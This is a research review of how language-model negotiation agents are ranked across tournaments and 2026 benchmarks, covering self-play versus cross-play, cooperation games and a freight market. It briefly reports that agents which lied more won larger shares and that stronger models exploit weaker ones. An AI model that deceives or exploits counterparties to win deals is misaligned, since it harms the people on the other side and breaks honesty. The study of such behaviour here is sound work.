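| ERNIE 4.5 | 81.4% (9) | 7 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% (11) | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| o4-mini-high | 78.0% (12) | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% (13) | 10 | 4 | 6 |

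### Does the order agree across the three settings?

The models' rankings in self-play and cross-play agree only partly. The negotiations with people can't show whether the rankings hold against human opponents, because GPT-5 was the only model that took part.

Across all 13 models, the published averages give a rank correlation of 0.45 between the value created in self-play and the overall cross-play rating. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in cross-play than in self-play. It took the largest share of any model in the cross-play job-offer case, but two copies of it created less value than most other pairs in a very similar case.

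The change of opponent may not explain the difference in rankings. Self-play measured how much total value the parties created, while cross-play measured how they divided it, and these take different skills. The cases also differed, and even within cross-play, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked near the top when there were several terms to trade but 11th when price was the only term.

The self-play and cross-play rankings agreed much better when the models had a planning aid, with the rank correlation rising to 0.79. With the aid, models summarised the offers so far, inferred the other side's priorities and wrote a plan before each message. This mostly helped the weaker models. Some of the disagreement without the aid may therefore come from models that struggled to keep track of a complicated deal.

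The results against humans suggest that a model's level of success changes with the opponent. In *Hire Talent*, GPT-5 with the planning aid was the top-rated model, and its rating implies an average share of about 62 percent against the other models. Against MBA students it got 46 percent, which was not significantly different from an even split. The students had taken a negotiation course and just received coaching on deals with several terms. In a separate case about the price of a small property, GPT-5 took 60 percent against the students.

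The cross-play ranking has no term for a model doing unusually well or badly against a particular opponent. Zhu and colleagues tested it on negotiations they had held back, and its predictions of pie share were off by about 14 percentage points on average. But the models in those negotiations also appeared in the rest of the data, so this test doesn't show how well the ranking predicts results against new opponents. Since the team has published its data, others could remove one opponent at a time, refit the ranking and see whether it predicts the missing results.

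### Five models buying and selling

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five models bargain over products from Craigslist and Amazon. Every model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, for 15,000 negotiations in total. Of the 600 products, 400 were worth more to the buyer than to the seller, so both sides could gain from a deal. For the other 200, any deal would leave at least one side worse off than no deal.

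The ranking multiplies an agent's average share of the gains by its deal rate, using only the 400 products with gains to share. OpenAI's o3 came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second in both buying and selling. The other three models changed places between the two roles.

The reported results also allow a rough version of the calculation from ANL 2022 that separates an agent from its opponents. If there were no special matchups, a buyer's share against a given seller would be

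buyer's average share + (average share of all buyers against that seller − average share of all buyers).

Buyers averaged 37.1 percent overall. The table applies the formula to the four pairings whose shares Bergemann and colleagues single out in their discussion.

| Buyer | Seller | Predicted buyer's share | Actual buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 60.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | o3 | 10.2% | 11.6% |
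| o3 | o3 | 33.1% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 48.4% | 48.5% |

The predictions are all within 1.5 percentage points of the actual shares, which range from 12 to 62 percent. In the 2022 ANAC results, by contrast, SmartAgent's utility was more than 20 points away from such a prediction against both AgentFish and MiCRO. The opponent strongly affects the shares in this round robin, but the effect seems to be much the same for everyone, which keeps a ranking stable.

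This evidence is limited because it covers only four of 25 pairings and the shares count only successful deals. Much of the variation among the ANAC agents came from stubborn agents failing to reach deals with each other. Here, when a deal was worth making, every model reached one at least 86 percent of the time in each role.

### Deals worse than no deal

o3's success looks different on the 200 products where no price can benefit both sides. Suppose a seller needs at least $100 and the buyer values the item at $80. At $75, the buyer gains $5 and the seller loses $25, so together they are $20 worse off than if they had made no deal.

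When o3 was the buyer, its opponents accepted loss-making deals in 5 percent of these negotiations on average. GPT-4.1 accepted them 11.5 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 9.5 percent, while o3 never did when selling to a copy of itself. Against any other buyer, sellers accepted such deals no more than 0.4 percent of the time.

These losses don't affect o3's rank because the score leaves out all 200 products. Social welfare on the other 400 wouldn't reflect them either. Welfare depends on which deals close, since the price only divides the gains. Of the five models, o3 had the highest deal rate in both roles, at 98.0 percent as buyer and 95.6 percent as seller. Judged by deal rate alone, it would look like the most cooperative, even though it took 77 percent of the gains when selling.

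Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer but had the lowest deal rate, 86.4 percent. It often left negotiations early, so the low rate doesn't mean it was unwilling to share. Bergemann and colleagues warn against making agents agreeable by default when they have to compete.

### Why a stable winner isn't a stable cooperator

A win rate shows which side got more, but not how much value the two sides created or how far apart they finished. For example, MiCRO outscored every opponent on average in the 2022 ANAC tournament, so it would have had a perfect win record against any selection of those agents. But its combined utility with ChargingBoul was 1.586, and with ProcrastinAgent only 0.189.

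Scoring by wins can also penalize cooperation directly. In SocialGym's Bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide ten tokens, and the player with more tokens at the end wins. A player who accepts an offer of four falls two behind the opponent, who gets six. If the player refuses, neither gets anything and the gap stays the same. GPT-5-mini accepted 81 percent of offers below half and won 56 percent of its games, while GPT-4o accepted only 22 percent and won 76 percent. Every refusal destroyed ten tokens, so GPT-4o's refusals would lower its score in a ranking based on social welfare.

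He and colleagues leave four cooperation and coordination games out of the Elo ratings and report separate win rates for them. A win still means scoring more than the other players, so a tie doesn't count. In the Stag Hunt, where players do best by all hunting the same large animal, a group that cooperated perfectly and tied would have a win rate of zero. The researchers note that the win rates don't measure how often a group succeeded together.

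Pie share is more informative than a win rate, but, like a win rate, it doesn't measure the size of the pie. An even split gives a share of 50 percent whether the pie is large or tiny. A failed negotiation creates no pie, so it has no share. With the planning aid, Grok 3 rose from fifth to second in PieArena's overall ranking while its deal rate fell from 93 to 87 percent.

Zhu and colleagues also found that agents that lied more than their opponents tended to get larger shares, while agents with better reputations tended to get smaller ones. Language models judged both lying and reputation from the transcripts. The effects were modest, about 2 percentage points of pie share for a typical difference between two agents, and they don't prove that lying caused the gains. Still, a stable ranking on pie share could partly reflect how willing agents are to mislead.

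To find out whether an agent's cooperation is stable, researchers would need to report deal rates, total value and the partner's gains separately for each kind of opponent. PieArena's data would allow this for its 13 models. If an agent's partners did well whether they were soft, stubborn or easily misled, that would be much better evidence that it is cooperative than a stable rank would be.

### Are language models a narrower pool?

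If language models all bargain in similar ways, replacing one opponent with another changes little, so a ranking could look stable. Such similarity is plausible because most models learned from similar text and their developers trained them to be helpful, but the evidence for it is mixed.

In the bilateral-trade study, four of the five sellers opened at between 1.97 and 2.14 times their costs, while o3 opened at 3.04 times. All five had the same prompt, which included expert advice to open high and concede slowly, and this may explain some of the similarity. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four language models with human negotiators and also found that the models used a limited range of strategies.

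*The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) points the other way, reporting that its models "do not cluster" and that each had its own pattern of bargaining. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have similar scores on general benchmarks but performed very differently as negotiators. However, a ranking can stay stable even when models differ in how well they bargain. It would change with the opponents if the models had different styles that did well against different opponents.

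Agreement rates give a rough idea of how many extreme styles a pool contains. Among the 2022 ANAC agents, they ranged from 57 percent for SmartAgent to nearly 100 percent for AgentFish. Rates for PieArena's models, with their ordinary prompts, ranged from 79 to 96.5 percent. The games are too different for an exact comparison, but none of the language models was as hardline as SmartAgent.

PieArena's selection process helped keep such agents out. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and removed those that were unreliable or that agreed to an impossible deal. Of the 149 that remained, only 20 reached a valid deal with their own copy in all six test negotiations. This is a sensible way to find working negotiators, but it also removes any model that holds out so firmly that it sometimes fails to reach a deal with its own copy. SmartAgent, which does badly against its own copy, would almost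 certainly have failed this test.

Another possible reason for similar results is that models don't adapt much to their opponents. Cosentino and colleagues found that a model can understand its partner's priorities without using them strategically. Such a model will bargain in much the same way with everyone, but its results may still change with the opponent. SmartAgent was stubborn with everyone, and its results still depended heavily on how the other side responded.

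An agent can also exploit habits that a whole pool shares. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) used tens of thousands of opponents in language-based bargaining games to estimate the lowest share that opponents would accept. More patient opponents held out for more, but the increase was far smaller than bargaining theory predicts. An agent tuned to this habit could do well across the pool but ask too much of an opponent that followed the theory.

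Current models may not stay this similar, because it is easy to change how a model bargains. In the MIT competition, The Art of the Deal and Mr. Nice Guy were the same model with different prompts. Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on transcripts of another model's negotiations, which roughly doubled the two models' share of the gains but lowered their deal rates. People who deploy agents could use either prompting or fine-tuning, so an agent may meet much more varied opponents than it would in a tournament where every model has the same standard prompt.

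Adding other kinds of program would widen the pool of opponents further. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* tested language models in a market with rule-based, optimising and trained negotiators. The language models lost to the two strongest of these negotiators in most comparisons. A tournament among language models alone would not have revealed that weakness, even if its ranking had been stable.

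## Four 2026 experiments that vary the other agents on purpose

Four experiments from 2026 deliberately varied how capable the other agents were, whether an agent kept the same partner, how its counterparty bargained, and how many rivals wanted the same deal. In most of the tournaments so far, researchers took whichever opponents entered and worked out afterwards how much they had mattered. The Concordia organisers also chose partners deliberately, but they changed the situations at the same time.

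### Stronger and weaker language models

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked whether a more capable agent increases the joint gains or just takes more from a weaker one. They ran over 5,000 games with more than 30 language models and found both effects.

Their agents divided a set of items, bargained over a treaty, or decided which public projects to fund. The researchers varied the number of agents, up to ten, and how strongly their interests conflicted. They measured capability mainly by a model's Elo rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

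Zhang, Chen and colleagues warn that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that helps someone and harms nobody. They found that play shifts from fair to exploitative within the range of current leading models. As an invented example, suppose two equally capable agents find gains worth 10 points and take 5 each. One side then switches to a stronger model. The agents now find 12 points, but the stronger one takes 8, leaving the weaker one with 4, one fewer than before.

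Calling a division exploitative requires a standard of fairness. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, used the Nash bargaining solution for the items and the treaties. For the public projects it used Lindahl cost sharing, in which people pay in proportion to what a project is worth to them. If a $90 park is worth $80 to one neighbour and $40 to another, the first pays $60 and the second pays $30.

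The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in item division and treaties, while the ICML paper reports that capability gaps affected treaty bargaining the least of any game. The two studies may be measuring different things, but it remains unclear how well treaty negotiation protects the weaker side.

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that results no longer rose steadily with capability when interests conflicted strongly. Letting models reason longer before replying did not reliably improve their bargaining either.

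*When LLM Agents Negotiate* provides a partial check from supply-chain bargaining. Its most capable group of models achieved 98.9 percent of the possible joint value, the middle group 96.4 percent and the least capable 91.0 percent. But how the two sides divided that value depended mainly on which company made the model and how patient the parties were. Delay could also cancel the advantage of capability. Qwen3-Max, from the top group, took 3.75 rounds on average and kept only 50.8 percent of the value after the discount for delay, less than any model in the bottom group.

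If the relation between capability and results holds up, someone about to face a model that nobody has tested as a negotiator could use its general rating to estimate how the bargaining will go. But a general rating doesn't capture a model's bargaining style or the effect of its prompt, both of which mattered in earlier tournaments.

### CoopEval: a new partner every round

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied what makes selfish agents cooperate. They used four social dilemmas, games in which everyone would gain if all cooperated but self-interest leads each player to defect. The players were GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Each player was instructed to maximise its own points.

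In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. When each of the four games lasted a single round, all the newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated.

The researchers then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile. The simplest was repetition with the same partner, with an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. Suppose the partner cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. An agent that always cooperates can expect

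2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points,

while one that defects immediately can expect

3 + 0.8 × 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 7 points.

In the reputation version, agents got a new partner each round and saw what that partner had done in its last three rounds. Cooperating can still benefit an agent, because later partners can punish it for how it treated earlier ones. A more detailed version also showed agents the records of their partner's past partners.

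The remaining rules rely on commitments. A mediator plays for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. For example, it could cooperate if both agents delegate and defect if only one does, so that an agent never does worse by delegating.

A contract transfers points between players depending on what they do. Suppose anyone who defects against a cooperator must give that cooperator 1.5 points. Cooperating then earns more than defecting whatever the other player does. It earns 2 points instead of 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector. In the experiment, the models proposed their own mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

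The table shows average payoffs over the four games, where 0 is what agents get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates.

| Rule | Average over all pairings | After users switch to better models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner every round | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner every round, with record | 0.32 | – |
| New partner every round, with detailed record | 0.23 | – |
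| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Changing partners roughly halved the benefit of repeated play. The exact drop is uncertain because both averages have error margins of about 0.14. Changing partners also changed what the agents knew, because they had each partner's record with others instead of a shared history with that partner.

In the opening round of the reputation version, before any agent had a record, all but the two Gemini models defected against strangers 50 to 100 percent of the time in two of the four games. Later, the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so a good reputation helped an agent very little. Those same models were often willing to cooperate when they expected to meet the partner again.

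The right-hand column comes from a simulation in which users gradually move to whichever models earn most. Under every rule tested except "None", this shift drove out the models that cooperated badly and brought payoffs close to the maximum. It also changed the rankings. In the three-player game with contracts, Qwen3-30B fell from second best, when all six models were equally common, to second worst by the end. Tewolde and colleagues say that in games like these, an agent's performance can only be measured relative to a population.

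For an unseen counterparty, the middle column is probably the safer guide, because users may not switch away from models that cooperate badly.

Individual scores also need careful interpretation. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" there. A ranking by points would put Claude near the bottom, much as ANAC's ranking did with AgentFish.

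Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* presents the experiment as the start of a wider programme to help designers choose rules for multi-agent systems. This shifts the question from whether an agent is cooperative to whether the rules would make a selfish agent act cooperatively.

### TERMS-Bench: counterparties built to a specification

When two language models negotiate badly, it is hard to tell which one is at fault. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing one of the models with a simulator whose rules are all known.

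Each negotiation concerns a single price. The simulated counterparty has a limit on what it will pay or accept, a degree of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Formulas determine all its offers and acceptances, and GPT-5.2 only puts them into words. The tested agent sees the prices and messages but not the counterparty's limit, urgency or stance. Every agent faces the same 1,800 situations, and in a third of them no deal suits both sides.

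The simulator has six families of counterparty behaviour. Candid and Taciturn follow the same economic rules, but only Candid's messages reveal its stance. If an agent does worse against Candid than against Taciturn, the extra information in those messages is the likely cause. Expressive and Strategic form a similar pair but react more strongly to the agent's recent offers. Stochastic adds random noise to prices and messages, while Adversarial is usually aggressive and applies pressure.

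The table shows five of the 13 language models and a simple program that always concedes 30 percent of the remaining distance to its limit. It covers only the situations where a deal was possible. The last column is the agent's deal rate minus its share of the gains.

| Agent | Deal rate | Agent's share of possible gains | Counterparty's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.4% | 29.9% |
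| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 68.6% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 60.6% | 38.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 18.9% | 33.3% |
| Fixed 30% concession | 99.9% | 38.7% | 61.2% |

All the models except GPT-4o-mini reached a deal at least 95 percent of the time, so they differ mainly in how much of the gains they take. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first because it leaves its counterparty less than a third of the gains. Doubao closes nearly every deal and splits the gains almost evenly, but it ranks 12th of 13. The benchmark measures bargaining strength. An evaluator looking for a considerate partner might well prefer Doubao, though its even splits could reflect weak bargaining rather than a willingness to share.

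Warm prompts helped in the MIT competition, where every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, largely by preventing failed negotiations. The newer models tested here rarely failed to agree, so warm prompts may help them less.

### Finding the cause of a bad result

The researchers know the simulator's rules, so they can calculate the best possible strategy against it. They then reran negotiations and gave the agent extra information. In one version, they gave it the exact probability of each counterparty type, given the offers so far. In another, they told it the actual type.

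For Claude Opus 4.6, the probabilities closed 18 percent of the gap to the best strategy, and the type itself closed another 53 percent. The remaining 29 percent came from using this information poorly. For GPT-4o-mini, poor use of the information accounted for 98 percent of a much larger gap. A tournament average would show which model scored lower, but not how much each of these factors contributed.

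All 13 models got less when the counterparty's messages revealed its stance. The loss ranged from 0.9 to 6.3 percent of the possible gains and was statistically significant for nine models. TERMS-Bench concludes that friendly messages led agents to concede too much. This fits the example of the MIT buyer who paid a friendly seller more than the store price, but the TERMS-Bench evidence comes from controlled comparisons.

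The models' estimates of the counterparty's type did not improve over ten rounds, and often got worse. The models that Cosentino and colleagues tested also gained little from knowing a counterparty's priorities, and their final agreements depended heavily on opening offers. Both experiments suggest that having time to study a stranger doesn't necessarily help an agent do better against them.

Each model also kept much the same bargaining style against all six families. This makes its behaviour easier to predict, though not necessarily its results, as SmartAgent showed.

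### Counterparties outside the specification

The six families leave out some quite ordinary negotiators. In simplified form, the simulator decides how far to concede as follows:

fraction conceded = base rate + effect of urgency + effect of stance − c × (size of the agent's recent concession).

A seller that last asked for $100 and would accept as little as $60 drops to $90 if the fraction is 0.25. The coefficient c ranges from 0.30 for a conciliatory Candid counterparty to 2.60 for an aggressive Adversarial one. Because c is always positive, every counterparty concedes less after the agent makes a large concession, though it is still more likely to accept a better offer.

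MiCRO, which matches its opponent's concessions, does nearly the opposite. An agent that learned from TERMS-Bench to hold firm could reach a stalemate with it. A person who returns favours would also fall outside the specification.

The counterparty's prices and acceptances also don't depend on what the agent says, so insults, threats and good arguments have no effect on them. The counterparty can walk out only when the current offer is worse than its limit, so it never rejects a profitable deal because the agent was rude. A test like this can show whether an agent is swayed by what others say, but not whether it can persuade them.

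TERMS-Bench repeated the test for 11 models using price data for 831 Amazon products. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.90, and the paper concludes that the weaknesses come from the agents, not the artificial test. But the counterparties followed the same formulas as before. The new prices alone shrank the loss from revealing messages for all 11 models, typically by about 4 percentage points, which is as large as many of the original losses. A different kind of counterparty could change that loss more.

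The paper acknowledges that its families do not cover every kind of real negotiator, and it leaves tests with people and tests of deals on several issues for later work.

### A freight market with rotating rivals

In the experiments above, an agent that agrees on a price has a deal. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, from November 2026, adds a stage in which an agent can still lose that deal to a competitor. Every shipper bargains with every carrier at the same time, for up to 12 turns, over the rate for moving the shipper's goods. A matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers, with shippers preferring the lowest rate they have agreed and carriers the highest.

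Suppose two carriers reach deals with the same shipper, one at $1,500 and the other at $1,450. The shipper takes the cheaper deal. The $1,500 carrier bargained better, but it earns nothing unless another shipper hires it.

Nine programs competed as both shippers and carriers. In a balanced market, all nine were present on each side. The researchers then removed two programs from one side and ran 12 negotiations for each of the 36 possible pairs, so every program sat out equally often. Removing two carriers leaves the other carriers with fewer rivals, while removing two shippers leaves nine carriers competing for seven shippers.

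The table gives results for five of the carriers. The margin is the agreed rate minus the route's average price, or 0 if the negotiation ends without a match.

| Carrier | Match rate: balanced | Match rate: fewer carriers | Match rate: fewer shippers | Margin: balanced | Margin: fewer carriers | Margin: fewer shippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL (trained without rivals) | 62% | 84% | 16% | $90 | $142 | $41 |
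| IS (searches over possible offers) | 69% | 82% | 23% | $71 | $115 | $31 |
| ML2 (imitates another program) | 79% | 84% | 62% | $99 | $112 | $65 |
| RL2 (trained with rivals) | 92% | 93% | 92% | $29 | $36 | $36 |
| R (fixed rules) | 93% | 93% | 94% | −$46 | −$19 | −$62 |

RL learned by bargaining with one counterparty at a time, and its reward depended on the price it got, so it could not learn that a customer might agree to a price and then go elsewhere. It had the highest margin of the nine when there were fewer carriers, but when there were fewer shippers its match rate collapsed and it fell to fifth.

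The reason seems to be that RL still won good prices but had become too expensive for most shippers. Dividing margins by match rates gives earnings of about $255 per match for RL and $105 for ML2 when shippers were scarce. Removing two shippers lowered the average match rate across all nine carriers only from 82 to 67 percent, but RL and IS accounted for about 70 percent of the lost matches.

RL2 learned in a market with rivals and kept its customers in every condition. The training may not be the reason, since R had no training and was just as steady. RL2 was also a poor bargainer. As a shipper, it opened at about 94 percent of the most it could pay, and carriers accepted at once. The researchers trace this to a flaw in its training, which kept the input describing its other negotiations constant. Its high match rate could easily be mistaken for cooperativeness, even though RL2 was giving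 money away by mistake.

In this design, an agent's result can depend on parties it never bargains with. Renting's method of leaving sessions out of the average would fail in this market, because removing one carrier changes which shippers are available to the others.

The rotation reveals less about individual rivals because the reported results pool all 36 pairs. They show what happens when two programs are missing, but not which programs' absence matters most. Readers could analyze each pair separately using the public logs, but 12 negotiations per pair would give only rough answers.

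Its evidence on language models is weaker still. The nine models came from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters, so they were small and mostly old by the standards of late 2026. Each model used one fixed prompt and played only 40 negotiations per role in a small market with fixed rivals, so the rotation never applied to them. The largest DeepSeek model found a match 2.5 percent of the time because it kept running past the 90-second limit on the researchers' computer. As a carrier, it still scored significantly better than R, because R lost money on its deals and a carrier without a match scores 0.

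All four authors work for Freight Technologies, which develops negotiation software for freight. They disclose this and have published their code. Their affiliation matters most for the finding that their own programs beat the language models, and others should repeat that test with current models.

### Preparing for an unseen counterparty

The scaling study comes closest to predicting how a particular new model would do, because it links results to a rating that many models already have. Researchers could test this by leaving out every model from one developer, fitting the relation to the rest, and predicting the missing models' results. Accurate predictions for a whole unfamiliar family would be much stronger evidence than a curve that fits the models already in the data.

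TERMS-Bench is better at explaining an agent's behavior than at predicting how it will do against a new opponent. Users can learn from its results that an agent gives in to friendly messages, which is useful to know before the agent negotiates with anyone. But to predict how the agent will do against a new opponent, they also need some idea of which family that opponent resembles, and it may resemble none of them. The team could measure how much this matters by letting developers tune their agents on five families and scoring them on the sixth.

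CoopEval's contracts avoid much of the problem. Under the example contract above, an agent does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, so it doesn't need to predict the partner. But both sides have to accept the contract, and something has to enforce it. The models also played simple games with known payoffs. Negotiators usually hide what a deal is worth to them, and a contract that punishes defection is harder to write when neither side can tell whether the other is being greedy or has a poor fallback.

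In a market like the freight one, a carrier could predict exactly what a shipper will agree to and still lose the job to a cheaper carrier it has never encountered. Testing for this requires holding back some rivals as well as some counterparties until the final evaluation, and varying the two groups separately to tell their effects apart.
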